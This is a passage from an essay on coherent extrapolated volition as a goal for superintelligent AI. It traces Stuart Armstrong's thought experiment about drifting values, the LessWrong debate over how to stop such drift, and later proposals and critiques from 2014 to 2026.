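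The objector has a point, because the torture example shows only that values gain no authority merely by descending from someone's earlier values. They might still gain authority if the person approved of every change along the way. To rule that out, the argument needs the earlier point that approving each step doesn't mean approving the final result. In reply, Armstrong drops the comparison with torture and says that, now he knows where the path ends, he must change the path he would want to follow. Becoming more altruistic, altering his own motives, and wanting to learn and grow all sound good to him, but he thinks he must give something up and isn't sure which.

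Armstrong concluded that his initial values should dominate when there is a large conflict, which leaves room for extrapolation to correct him on smaller matters. This resembles his proposal in *Chaining God* (2008), which he mentions in the post, to check a superintelligence through a chain of gradually less intelligent minds that reaches down to humans. The AI would work out the likely consequences of a moral system, and people would decide whether they could accept them. He thought people were hopeless at predicting such consequences but good at judging them. Likewise, in the 2013 post he rejects the path only once he sees where it leads. LessWrong's *AGI chaining* reports that Armstrong thought the earlier scheme was unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future, because the chain would learn only from present human values.

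### Looking for the bad step

Many commenters thought the chain contained bad reasoning. One, moridinamael, pointed out that to "value all worthwhile things" is to value all valuable things, which is circular. Armstrong 1 would probably notice this, and since CEV makes people more intelligent as well as kinder, Armstrong 5 should notice it more easily. The scenario relies on one clause of Yudkowsky's definition, "were more the people we wished we were", and leaves out most of what "knew more" and "thought faster" should contribute.

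Other steps have similar problems. Even if the boundary of sentience is blurred, it doesn't follow that all living things are equally sentient. A commenter called leplen argued that things have value in degrees, so Armstrong 4 could care about creatures in proportion to how sentient they are. Armstrong 7 would then have no reason for turmoil. He would face an ordinary trade-off, which leplen compared to choosing between saving money and buying a preferred brand of cereal, and people don't respond to such trade-offs with destruction. Another commenter objected that destroying life would also destroy genetic information that took billions of years to evolve, so someone who valued everything would do better to confine life to its home planet.

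Armstrong told this last critic to substitute a value drift of their own if his didn't work for them. A convincing substitute is hard to construct, because its steps must be neither mistakes nor discoveries, only changes in what someone cares about. If readers can see that a step is a mistake, a more intelligent self should see it too, and the drift will stop there. But if they find nothing wrong with any step, they have some reason to accept the conclusion, however strange. Murder-Gandhi meets this requirement better than Armstrong's own chain. None of the Gandhis miscalculates, and greater intelligence would not stop the drift unless they used it to look further ahead than the next few pills.

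One commenter proposed showing the AI the whole sequence as an example of how CEV should not work. Yudkowsky replied with an imagined scene in which the AI registers the example, then asks its programmer to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule prohibiting it. In Slepnev's continuation, the programmer admits that he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees and asks for the general rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

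Other participants tried to answer the AI's question. One would forbid the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague an instruction to preserve anybody's values. Another would forbid only the last step, because it is plainly wrong, while the earlier ones have some reasons behind them. A third pointed to the objection about small accretions in Caleiro's 2012 series. A fourth said that altruism needs a further principle to determine whom it covers. If the principle is to increase pleasure and avoid pain, altruism covers only creatures that can feel, which excludes viruses and rocks. This would stop Armstrong's chain, but it would require a programmer to write a moral principle into the machine, which CEV was supposed to make unnecessary.

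Slepnev joked that Yudkowsky's CEV had run into Yudkowsky's "Löb problem". That month Yudkowsky had announced a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, about machines that build successors with the same goals. If building each successor carries an independent chance of disaster, a long enough series will almost certainly end in one. Yudkowsky therefore wanted machines to use something like mathematical proof, which doesn't add a new risk at each step. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent system of reasoning cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. A machine that acts only on proof therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

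Armstrong's problem is nearly the reverse, since his selves approve their successors too easily. But in both cases a mind has to decide whether to trust another that is at least as capable. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löb obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. That doesn't solve the problem of the seven Armstrongs, because an agent that reasons with probabilities can still accept one small change after another.

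### Should the first self have a veto?

Lukas Gloor objected to letting Armstrong 1 reject the result on sight. As he understood CEV, each step has to be sound and agree with the values that Armstrong 1 holds for their own sake. Armstrong 1 should therefore have no vote on the final output until he has gone through all the arguments, since his present values may already imply something even more absurd without his knowing it. Gloor was virtually certain that something had gone wrong in Armstrong's example, but because of the reasoning at each step, not the conclusion.

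He cited population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, as a field where every theory he had heard of has highly counterintuitive results. Another commenter replied that philosophers and economists had proved this unavoidable, because every such theory must violate at least one condition that people find highly intuitive. The thread also included a comparison to an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasons would lead to rights for women.

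Gloor's objection is strong against rejecting an outcome merely because it is strange. It is weaker against Armstrong's argument as a whole, because Gloor assumes that the procedure can guarantee sound steps that stay true to the first self's values, which Armstrong doubts.

One participant proposed a compromise in which the AI simulates an argument between the first self and the last. If the first is convinced, the result stands. If he accepts Armstrong 4's values but not Armstrong 7's, the extrapolation stops where he is no longer convinced. Someone asked how the AI would tell conviction from hypnosis or clever manipulation. Armstrong 7's society might regard hypnosis as the ethical way to talk to lesser minds, because it saves resources. The proposer then ruled out any method that the other side would consider unfair if it had all the facts. Another reply pointed out that an AI that already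 knew which facts were morally relevant would hardly need CEV. Someone then suggested a text-only channel limited to if-then statements with probabilities attached, but was unsure whether it would rule out brainwashing or change many racists' minds. The next suggestion was to give each self whatever facts that self considered relevant, and to accept that a racist's extrapolation might stay racist.

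The commenter nigerweiss described a stricter veto. Before changing its picture of your values, the AI would predict all the further changes that would follow and check that your current values approve, so it would never assign you values you find objectionable now. This stops Armstrong's chain at the first step, but it also stops the AI from assigning a committed racist the values he would hold if he had seen more evidence and lost some of his biases, or from revising a devout believer's religion. The veto provides no way to distinguish Armstrong 1's horror at the end of life from a racist's horror at equality, a problem that Yudkowsky's Last Judge also had.

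As a compromise, nigerweiss suggested allowing only two or three steps between a person and their extrapolated self, a limit that could be changed later if the extrapolated self approved. Three steps would take Armstrong 1 as far as Armstrong 4, who cares equally about all sentient creatures and has just begun to wonder whether sentience matters. Armstrong 4 would then decide whether to allow more steps, much as the Gandhi at 95% decides about the sixth pill. A fixed limit would prevent him from making that decision, but someone would still have to define a step, since the same change can be made in two large steps or twenty small ones. In a 2026 discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a participant added that frequent checks catch a single large blunder but miss accumulated drift, which only a comparison across many steps reveals.

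A newcomer to the forum thought that this caution resembled a child's fear of growing up. Children can see that adults care more about work and less about play, and they might treat that as a problem to solve. Armstrong replied that his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did consider whether it would be moral, or even required, to allow "superbabies" with adult intelligence and children's preferences. Another commenter doubted that growing up changes people's aims so much, arguing that adults worry about jobs and bank accounts largely to keep the quality of life they had as children. That would make childhood a better example of learning new ways to reach old goals than of drift.

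### Many starting points, few destinations

Armstrong suggested studying the attractors of CEV, the sets of values at which repeated revision settles. He argued that if there are only a few, the process determines the outcome more than the initial values do. Someone answered that a small number might instead mean that objective morality exists. The next reply gave the example of ten trillion moral starting points leading to a thousand attractors. That would be too many attractors for a single moral truth, but the process would still be "clearly flawed".

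The commenter gjm asked why, since most methods of searching for a best answer have far fewer acceptable endpoints than starting points, and nobody takes this as a sign that they are broken. Someone suggested that the problem was having more than one attractor. A further reply accepted this but raised the possibility that morality itself might allow several right answers.

If we consider only the number of attractors, gjm is right. Students who begin with different guesses should all reach the same answer to a sum, and marbles dropped anywhere in a bowl all roll to the bottom. A better test would vary the procedure while keeping the person the same. If the person ends up with different values when the AI changes the size of the steps or the order of the arguments, the procedure determines much of the outcome.

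Armstrong's chain gives some reason to suspect that a person's original values would hardly affect where the process ends. From Armstrong 3 onwards, the selves keep asking what justifies the boundary of their concern, and they end up dropping every boundary they question. A man who began by caring only about his family could go through the same stages and finish in the same place, though his original values would affect how long it took.

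Larks, another commenter, preferred reflective equilibrium as a more conservative method. In Armstrong's scenario, a person's ordinary desires always change to fit his wish about what to value. In reflective equilibrium, he may revise either. Armstrong 1 might find that his wish for ever greater altruism clashes with his love of particular people, and moderate the wish. Larks expected this method to change people less overall, although it could still lead to only a few attractors.

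### Whether CEV already contains Armstrong's answer

Under Yudkowsky's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the AI first determines which desires a person wants it to count. Armstrong wants to be more altruistic, but he doesn't want that wish to count if it leads to Armstrong 7. If the AI told him where the wish led, as "knew more" seems to require, it would leave the wish out or limit it. On this reading, his reply to the objector shows CEV working properly.

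Yudkowsky also wrote that CEV should search for future horrors, and that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". But the extrapolated Armstrong 7 doesn't scream, because he approves of what he is about to do. Only Armstrong 1 is horrified, and whether the clause protects him depends on who "we" are. If the present self decides which desires count, the clause lets Armstrong 1 veto the outcome, but it gives the racist a veto too. If a wiser self decides, Armstrong 7 may be satisfied that the extrapolation ran as it should have. Since the AI settles this question first, the present self seems the more natural choice, but Yudkowsky also wanted moral growth that the present self might find shocking.

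Even if the present self has the final say, learning where its values would end up changes how they develop. Armstrong would then want to inspect the new outcome, and he might reject that too. Yudkowsky had noticed a related loop in 2004, since CEV has to predict a future that its own output will shape. He was still working out an order of evaluation that would keep the process from going on forever.

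In the 2013 thread, TsviBT suggested that "coherent" could apply to different extrapolations of one person as well as to different people. The AI would then act only on what you would want under nearly every reasonable extrapolation, so it would not have to choose a single path. TsviBT was almost certain that ending involuntary human death would qualify, and less sure about animals. If Armstrong 7 appeared on only a few paths, the AI would ignore him. This is the most promising answer in the thread, because it needs neither a rule for each step nor a veto for the first self. But it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable" and on the paths being different enough to lead to different conclusions. If you kept questioning, on nearly all of them, why concern should stop at any particular boundary, those paths might all lead to Armstrong 7.

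## Later uses and answers, 2014 to 2026

Nick Bostrom, whose parliamentary model Muehlhauser and crazy88 had borrowed, presented CEV in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an example of "indirect normativity", an idea close to Tarleton's "meta-level" approach. He argued for indirect normativity on the grounds that a superintelligence would be right more often than people on most subjects, so people should leave as much of the choice of its values to it as they can.

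Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom preferred CEV to programming in a list of values that might be wrong. He also thought it would give its designers hardly more say over the future than anyone else, so rival groups would have less reason to fight over who builds the machine. He argued that someone who is sure of their own moral views should even expect a wiser humanity to adopt those views.

A LessWrong reading group reached the book's discussion of CEV in February 2015. Its organiser, Katja Grace, listed objections, including Slepnev's argument that a group willing to honour everyone's wishes would not fight anyway, while an unwilling group has no reason to choose CEV. This argument leaves out groups that would share the future but don't trust their rivals to do the same. A common plan could help them, but only if they can check what their rivals are building, and CEV provides no way to do that.

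Grace also quoted the mathematician Olle Häggström, who suspected that human values contain a contradiction no extrapolation could remove. Most people would reject a future in which everyone lies in bed with electrodes stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, because it leaves nothing to strive for. They would prefer a future in which something is still missing. But a future that supplies the missing thing is better, almost by definition, and repeating this reasoning leads back to the future they rejected. Giving the present self a veto would not help, because it would reject the final future and every earlier one in the series. One way out is to deny that supplying what is missing always improves things, since a climber who wants to reach the summit doesn't want a helicopter to drop her there.

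One member of the group proposed testing an implementation of CEV on the values of people in the past, to see whether the results moved towards modern values. Caleiro guessed that most of the result would be the same whatever era the AI started from, but 2% to 20% would depend on historical circumstance. The test could reveal that kind of dependence but could not show that the shared part was right, because, as Slepnev had argued in 2010, any set of values is good by its own standards.

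### A target for a later AI

In 2016 Yudkowsky gave CEV a narrower role in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, published on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. He described CEV as what to do with a superintelligence if its makers are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated goal. Even phrases like "know more" are hard to specify, and he thought nobody was likely to get them right on the first attempt. He proposed that the first advanced machine be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs, and that its makers use it to get humanity out of immediate danger. CEV would come next, as a goal everyone could agree on in advance.

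This addresses the objection that CEV was too difficult to build first, but not Armstrong's objection, because reliable alignment makes things worse if the goal itself leads to the destruction of life.

Yudkowsky compared agreement on CEV to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a number into an AI, and a number halfway between would satisfy neither, but they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. The comparison is weaker for morality, because the electron has a mass whatever the physicists think. Yudkowsky accepted that people probably don't all have the same moral question in mind. But he argued that Alice can't easily persuade Carol to extrapolate Alice alone, since Carol has no reason to expect Alice's extrapolated wishes to be closer to her own than Bob's would be.

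Yudkowsky did not worry about small contradictions in a person's preferences. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helpful friend could offer all three at once, or let the person choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. If an extrapolation found no agreement even on not being killed by a paperclip-making machine, he would conclude that its designers had defined extrapolation badly. They should then rethink the definition, but not a dozen times, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

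He hoped that when people disagreed, strength of feeling would protect minorities. He thought vegans should not need to seize control of CEV to protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, and a small group that strongly objected could prevail. He suggested Bostrom's parliament as a model. In 2023 he added a correction from Thomas Cederborg, who had noticed that bargaining in the original parliament starts from a lottery that makes one random member dictator.

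Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%. They would be better off getting nothing, which is worth 0, so the 1% can demand the entire future in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery. He added that anyone who might overlook the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

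The page also expands the donors' veto into a procedure for dealing with a selfish majority, for example if 90% of people would happily own artificial minds as slaves. The AI first extrapolates everyone on Earth. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, who can only accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that would act without concern for others given unchecked power. The contributors then vote again, and a second rejection shuts the AI down. Yudkowsky thought those parts would have no grounds for complaint, because if acting unilaterally is acceptable, so is leaving them out unilaterally.

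This approach protects against selfishness better than a Last Judge does, because it has a fallback to try before shutting down. It does little about value drift. The contributors who vote are themselves extrapolated in the same way, so a chain of revisions that led humanity to Armstrong 7's values could lead them there too. The filter is also designed to remove indifference to others, whereas Armstrong 7 reached his values by extending his concern to everything.

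Yudkowsky also defended extrapolating only living humans, which Tomasik had called arbitrary. He argued that extrapolated animals might want something dreadful, and that if people on reflection care about animals or the dead, the extrapolation can include them later. He added that living people are the ones who might object to the project now. A commenter replied that equal shares are an odd choice if the aim is to avoid conflict, because they greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

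### Armstrong's alternative

By 2018 Armstrong was working on a method that would rely much less on what people might become. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong (2018) complained that people had tried to resolve conflicts between values too elegantly. Hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, is tidy because it ignores most of what people care about. He wanted a merely "adequate" method. Its results must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value should strongly influence those results unless the person's other values strongly oppose it.

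His example is someone who likes bacon and also wants to stay slim. The AI gives each of the person's values v a weight w(v), and estimates how far that value endorses each goal R, written e(v, R). The importance of a goal is then

max(0, Σ w(v) × e(v, R)),

where the sum runs over all the person's values. Suppose the wish to be slim has a weight of 0.8 and fully endorses slimness, while a feeling that weight doesn't matter has a weight of 0.5 and rejects slimness as a goal. With these invented numbers, slimness counts for 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the second feeling had a weight of 1, slimness would count for zero, not −0.2, because someone who doesn't care about being slim doesn't necessarily want to be fat.

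The same person may never have thought about liposuction. They would oppose it if it were introduced as lazy people cheating and support it if it were introduced as efficient people optimising, which is a small example of Marcello's path dependence. Armstrong would have the AI predict the person's opinion in many futures where it forms naturally, without the AI's interference, and use the average. He admitted that he had not yet defined "naturally", though much of the method depends on it. If half the futures lead to strong opposition and half to indifference, the AI would act on a mild opposition that the person holds in none of them. Armstrong allowed the futures to include philosophical argument or the first steps of CEV, but warned that relying heavily on them risked losing important parts of human values.

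In *Why we need a theory of human values* (2018), Armstrong explained why he would not define human values as the output of CEV. In everyday life, what people say they want, what they choose, what they regret, and what CEV would recommend roughly match. He compared this to a town with only sunny days and snowstorms, where a thermometer and a barometer are practically interchangeable but would stop agreeing if it rained. He argued that an AI would take people into unfamiliar situations, and that people would want some of these, such as a world without absolute poverty. If the methods then disagreed, people would need a theory of what values are to decide which to follow. Few researchers seem to have such a theory. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most did not define values and relied on preferences instead.

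A commenter thought that idealised people could look for flaws in their own thinking and correct them. Armstrong said this would "punt all the problems to the wiser versions of ourselves". He feared that the wiser versions might miss a problem, or notice it only after they had changed. He thought people should settle questions about values now, while they still agree with the selves who would decide, and leave technical problems for later.

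Armstrong objected for the same reason to plans that would let a simulated person think about morality for ten thousand years. He was much less worried about ten copies of himself spending a week each on ten theorems. Wei Dai asked why the simulated person couldn't spend the first few years working out how to prevent drift. Armstrong answered that people who proposed such plans to him often hadn't considered drift, and that nobody would lock safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years and trust the results. Wei Dai replied that ordinary life would soon be strange enough to change people's values too, so a carefully designed simulation might be safer. Another participant suggested running many copies from slightly different starting points, for anything from a week to ten thousand years, and checking how far they agreed before reading their answers. This would detect path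 dependence but miss any drift that all the copies shared.

In June 2019 Armstrong turned his ideas into a research agenda, which aims to have an AI build a utility function for one person at one time. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* discusses this agenda.

1. It identifies partial preferences in the person's present thinking. Each compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, and has a certain strength.
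2. It fills gaps by working out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. It avoids long stories and arguments that could change the person's mind, and gives less weight to answers about extreme situations.
3. It groups similar preferences and extends them to new cases. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become an aversion to violence and theft anywhere.
4. It combines the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own values, such as "I want to be more generous". These raise or lower the weights of ordinary preferences.
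5. It adds up the ordinary preferences with their new weights. A vague wish to live by some formal standard need not defeat a strong love for a particular person.
6. Its designers check the result for disasters, perhaps with a Last Judge.

Some people also have preferences about the method, such as wanting simple values to count for more, and these preferences can change how the AI carries out the later steps.

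The agenda limits drift because an improved self never chooses the next improvement. Armstrong 1's wish to be more altruistic increases the weight of his concern for others once, and his other preferences stay in the sum. If he strongly prefers that nobody kill everyone, that preference counts against any combination of his other preferences that would lead to everyone being killed.

However, the person's faults also stay in the sum. The method removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but Armstrong accepted that if someone is evil, their utility function "will reflect that evilness". Yudkowsky's extrapolated Fred repudiates the murder, but in Armstrong's method, Fred's wish to be rid of his hatred has only the weight he gives it today, and a stronger hatred may outweigh it.

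Armstrong knew that many people regard moral growth as part of who they are. His method allows for learning, and for preferences that depend on facts, such as wanting to be an anarchist if anarchism turns out to make people flourish. Combining many people's utility functions might also produce something like moral progress without changing any individual. He considered letting people's values become less selfish on a fixed schedule, but thought this was cheating because they would already know where their values would end up. People could instead leave some values open to change, though they would achieve less of what they want now. This trade-off is a loss for anyone who, like Yudkowsky, expects the future to be better partly because people's morals will have improved.

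The third step may also bring back what Armstrong wanted to avoid. He had hoped that ordinary machine learning could extend preferences to new cases. A commenter who valued positive conscious experiences pointed out that applying this preference everywhere requires knowing which physical systems have them, a hard philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it, and thought the work belonged in an earlier part of the agenda, on connecting mental symbols to the world. Either way, someone has to do the philosophy, and the answer could depend on how they do it.

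Adding up all values raises a different difficulty, because some may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect this possibility. Armstrong chose a utility function because he expected it to remain stable when a machine modifies itself, but that stability is no advantage if the AI distorts friendship and justice by measuring them on the same scale.

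In 2019 Armstrong gave the agenda at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI. By 2022 he was working on an approach he called concept extrapolation, which he explained in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. When the concepts behind an AI's goals break down, he wanted it to do what physicists did when they gave up the ether, the substance they had thought carried light. They found a new framework and carried over old results that had mentioned the ether. Armstrong was still extrapolating, but from concepts rather than from a person who keeps improving. He described the change as a move from finding people's idealised values to constructing "reasonable extensions" of the ones they have.

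### Does reflection converge?

Yudkowsky had long argued that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values could produce a future worth almost nothing to humans. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asked whether a future shaped by one human's values might be worth as little to another human. People share genes, bodies and much of their upbringing, but he saw no argument that this makes their values similar enough to prevent it. Two people can agree about everyday life and still want very different things once each has systematized their values and has the power to remake the universe to fit them. Armstrong's thermometer and barometer diverge in the same way. Carlsmith thought it plausible that most people would be "paperclippers relative to each other".

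If he is right, CEV would find little agreement to act on. A commenter on the essay objected to a related idea, that adding powerful beings with different values always leaves us worse off. By that reasoning, population growth should be bad for us, yet few people would expect to be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The objection is a good reason not to treat everyone with different values as a threat. It is less reassuring about CEV, because people in a large population can trade and pursue separate projects, while a superintelligence might have to choose one future for all of them.

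In earlier work, Carlsmith had also doubted that a single person's idealised values have special authority. People can be mistaken about how to get what they already value, and they can decide which hypothetical versions of themselves to listen to. But he thought they could not simply keep trying to match the self they would become, because they also have to choose who to become. Armstrong had made such a choice in 2013, when he saw where his path led and decided to change it.

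Later in 2024, a LessWrong commenter gathered more than a dozen objections to CEV, beginning with Marcello's. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had objected that there is no standard way to make a human more intelligent, so the designers must choose among possible changes. Charlie Steiner had argued that people's values don't exist in a form that an AI can simply read. The AI has to decide, for example, what to do when someone says different things at different times. The commenter expected extrapolation to produce almost arbitrary values that had little to do with the original person's.

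Several people accepted much of this and defended CEV anyway. One thought that human values were plainly path-dependent, but that if there are many worlds humanity would love, picking one at random would still be "a dang good outcome". Someone else quoted the commenter orthonormal, who had made a similar argument earlier. Orthonormal imagined a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano living together in comfort and immortality, with the AI doing whatever a large majority of them eventually agreed on. Small changes to this setup might lead to very different futures, but orthonormal would be happy with one chosen at random.

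The reply shows that CEV doesn't need a single correct result. But bad results must be rare, and that doesn't depend on how many results there are. Someone also has to judge which worlds are good, and in this reply the judges are people as they are now. Nothing in Armstrong 7's world would object to it, so if that world is a possible result, the reply works only if present people may exclude it.

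Another participant guessed that extrapolation would point in a fairly steady direction at first, such as for someone twice as intelligent who thinks for ten times as long, but might never settle as intelligence and thinking time increased further, much as a valley can seem to have a single lowest point from far away but have many hollows up close. The participant proposed stopping at a moderately superhuman level, where the result still made sense. This resembles nigerweiss's limit of two or three steps, and it is just as hard to know where to stop.

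A longer exchange concerned what "coherent" means. A defender of CEV argued that people already prefer some ways of thinking to others, and that using those preferences can make their values more consistent, if never fully consistent. The critic replied that the improved person could be extrapolated again, into another set of values. When the defender asked what the alternative to CEV was, the critic answered that the lack of one would not show that CEV made sense. The critic was right about this, but anyone who has to decide what a superintelligence should do will still need some answer.

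In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set a higher standard by asking whether humanity would reach a nearly best future. They assumed that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. They thought a narrow target could still be reached, since engineers build aeroplanes even though very few arrangements of metal can fly. But they doubted that most people would converge on the right moral view and act on it. If there are moral facts, they argued, the truth may be too alien to motivate anyone. If there are none, people who start with different moral views are unlikely to arrive at the same very specific values.

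This damages the 2024 defence of CEV less than it first appears to, because a future can be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill thought the most likely route to a nearly best future was for some people to converge and then trade with the rest. Those who care most about doing good could give up things that matter more to others, much as Tarleton's extrapolated individuals would bargain over a utility function. But threats like those of Cederborg's 1% could cancel or even reverse the gains.
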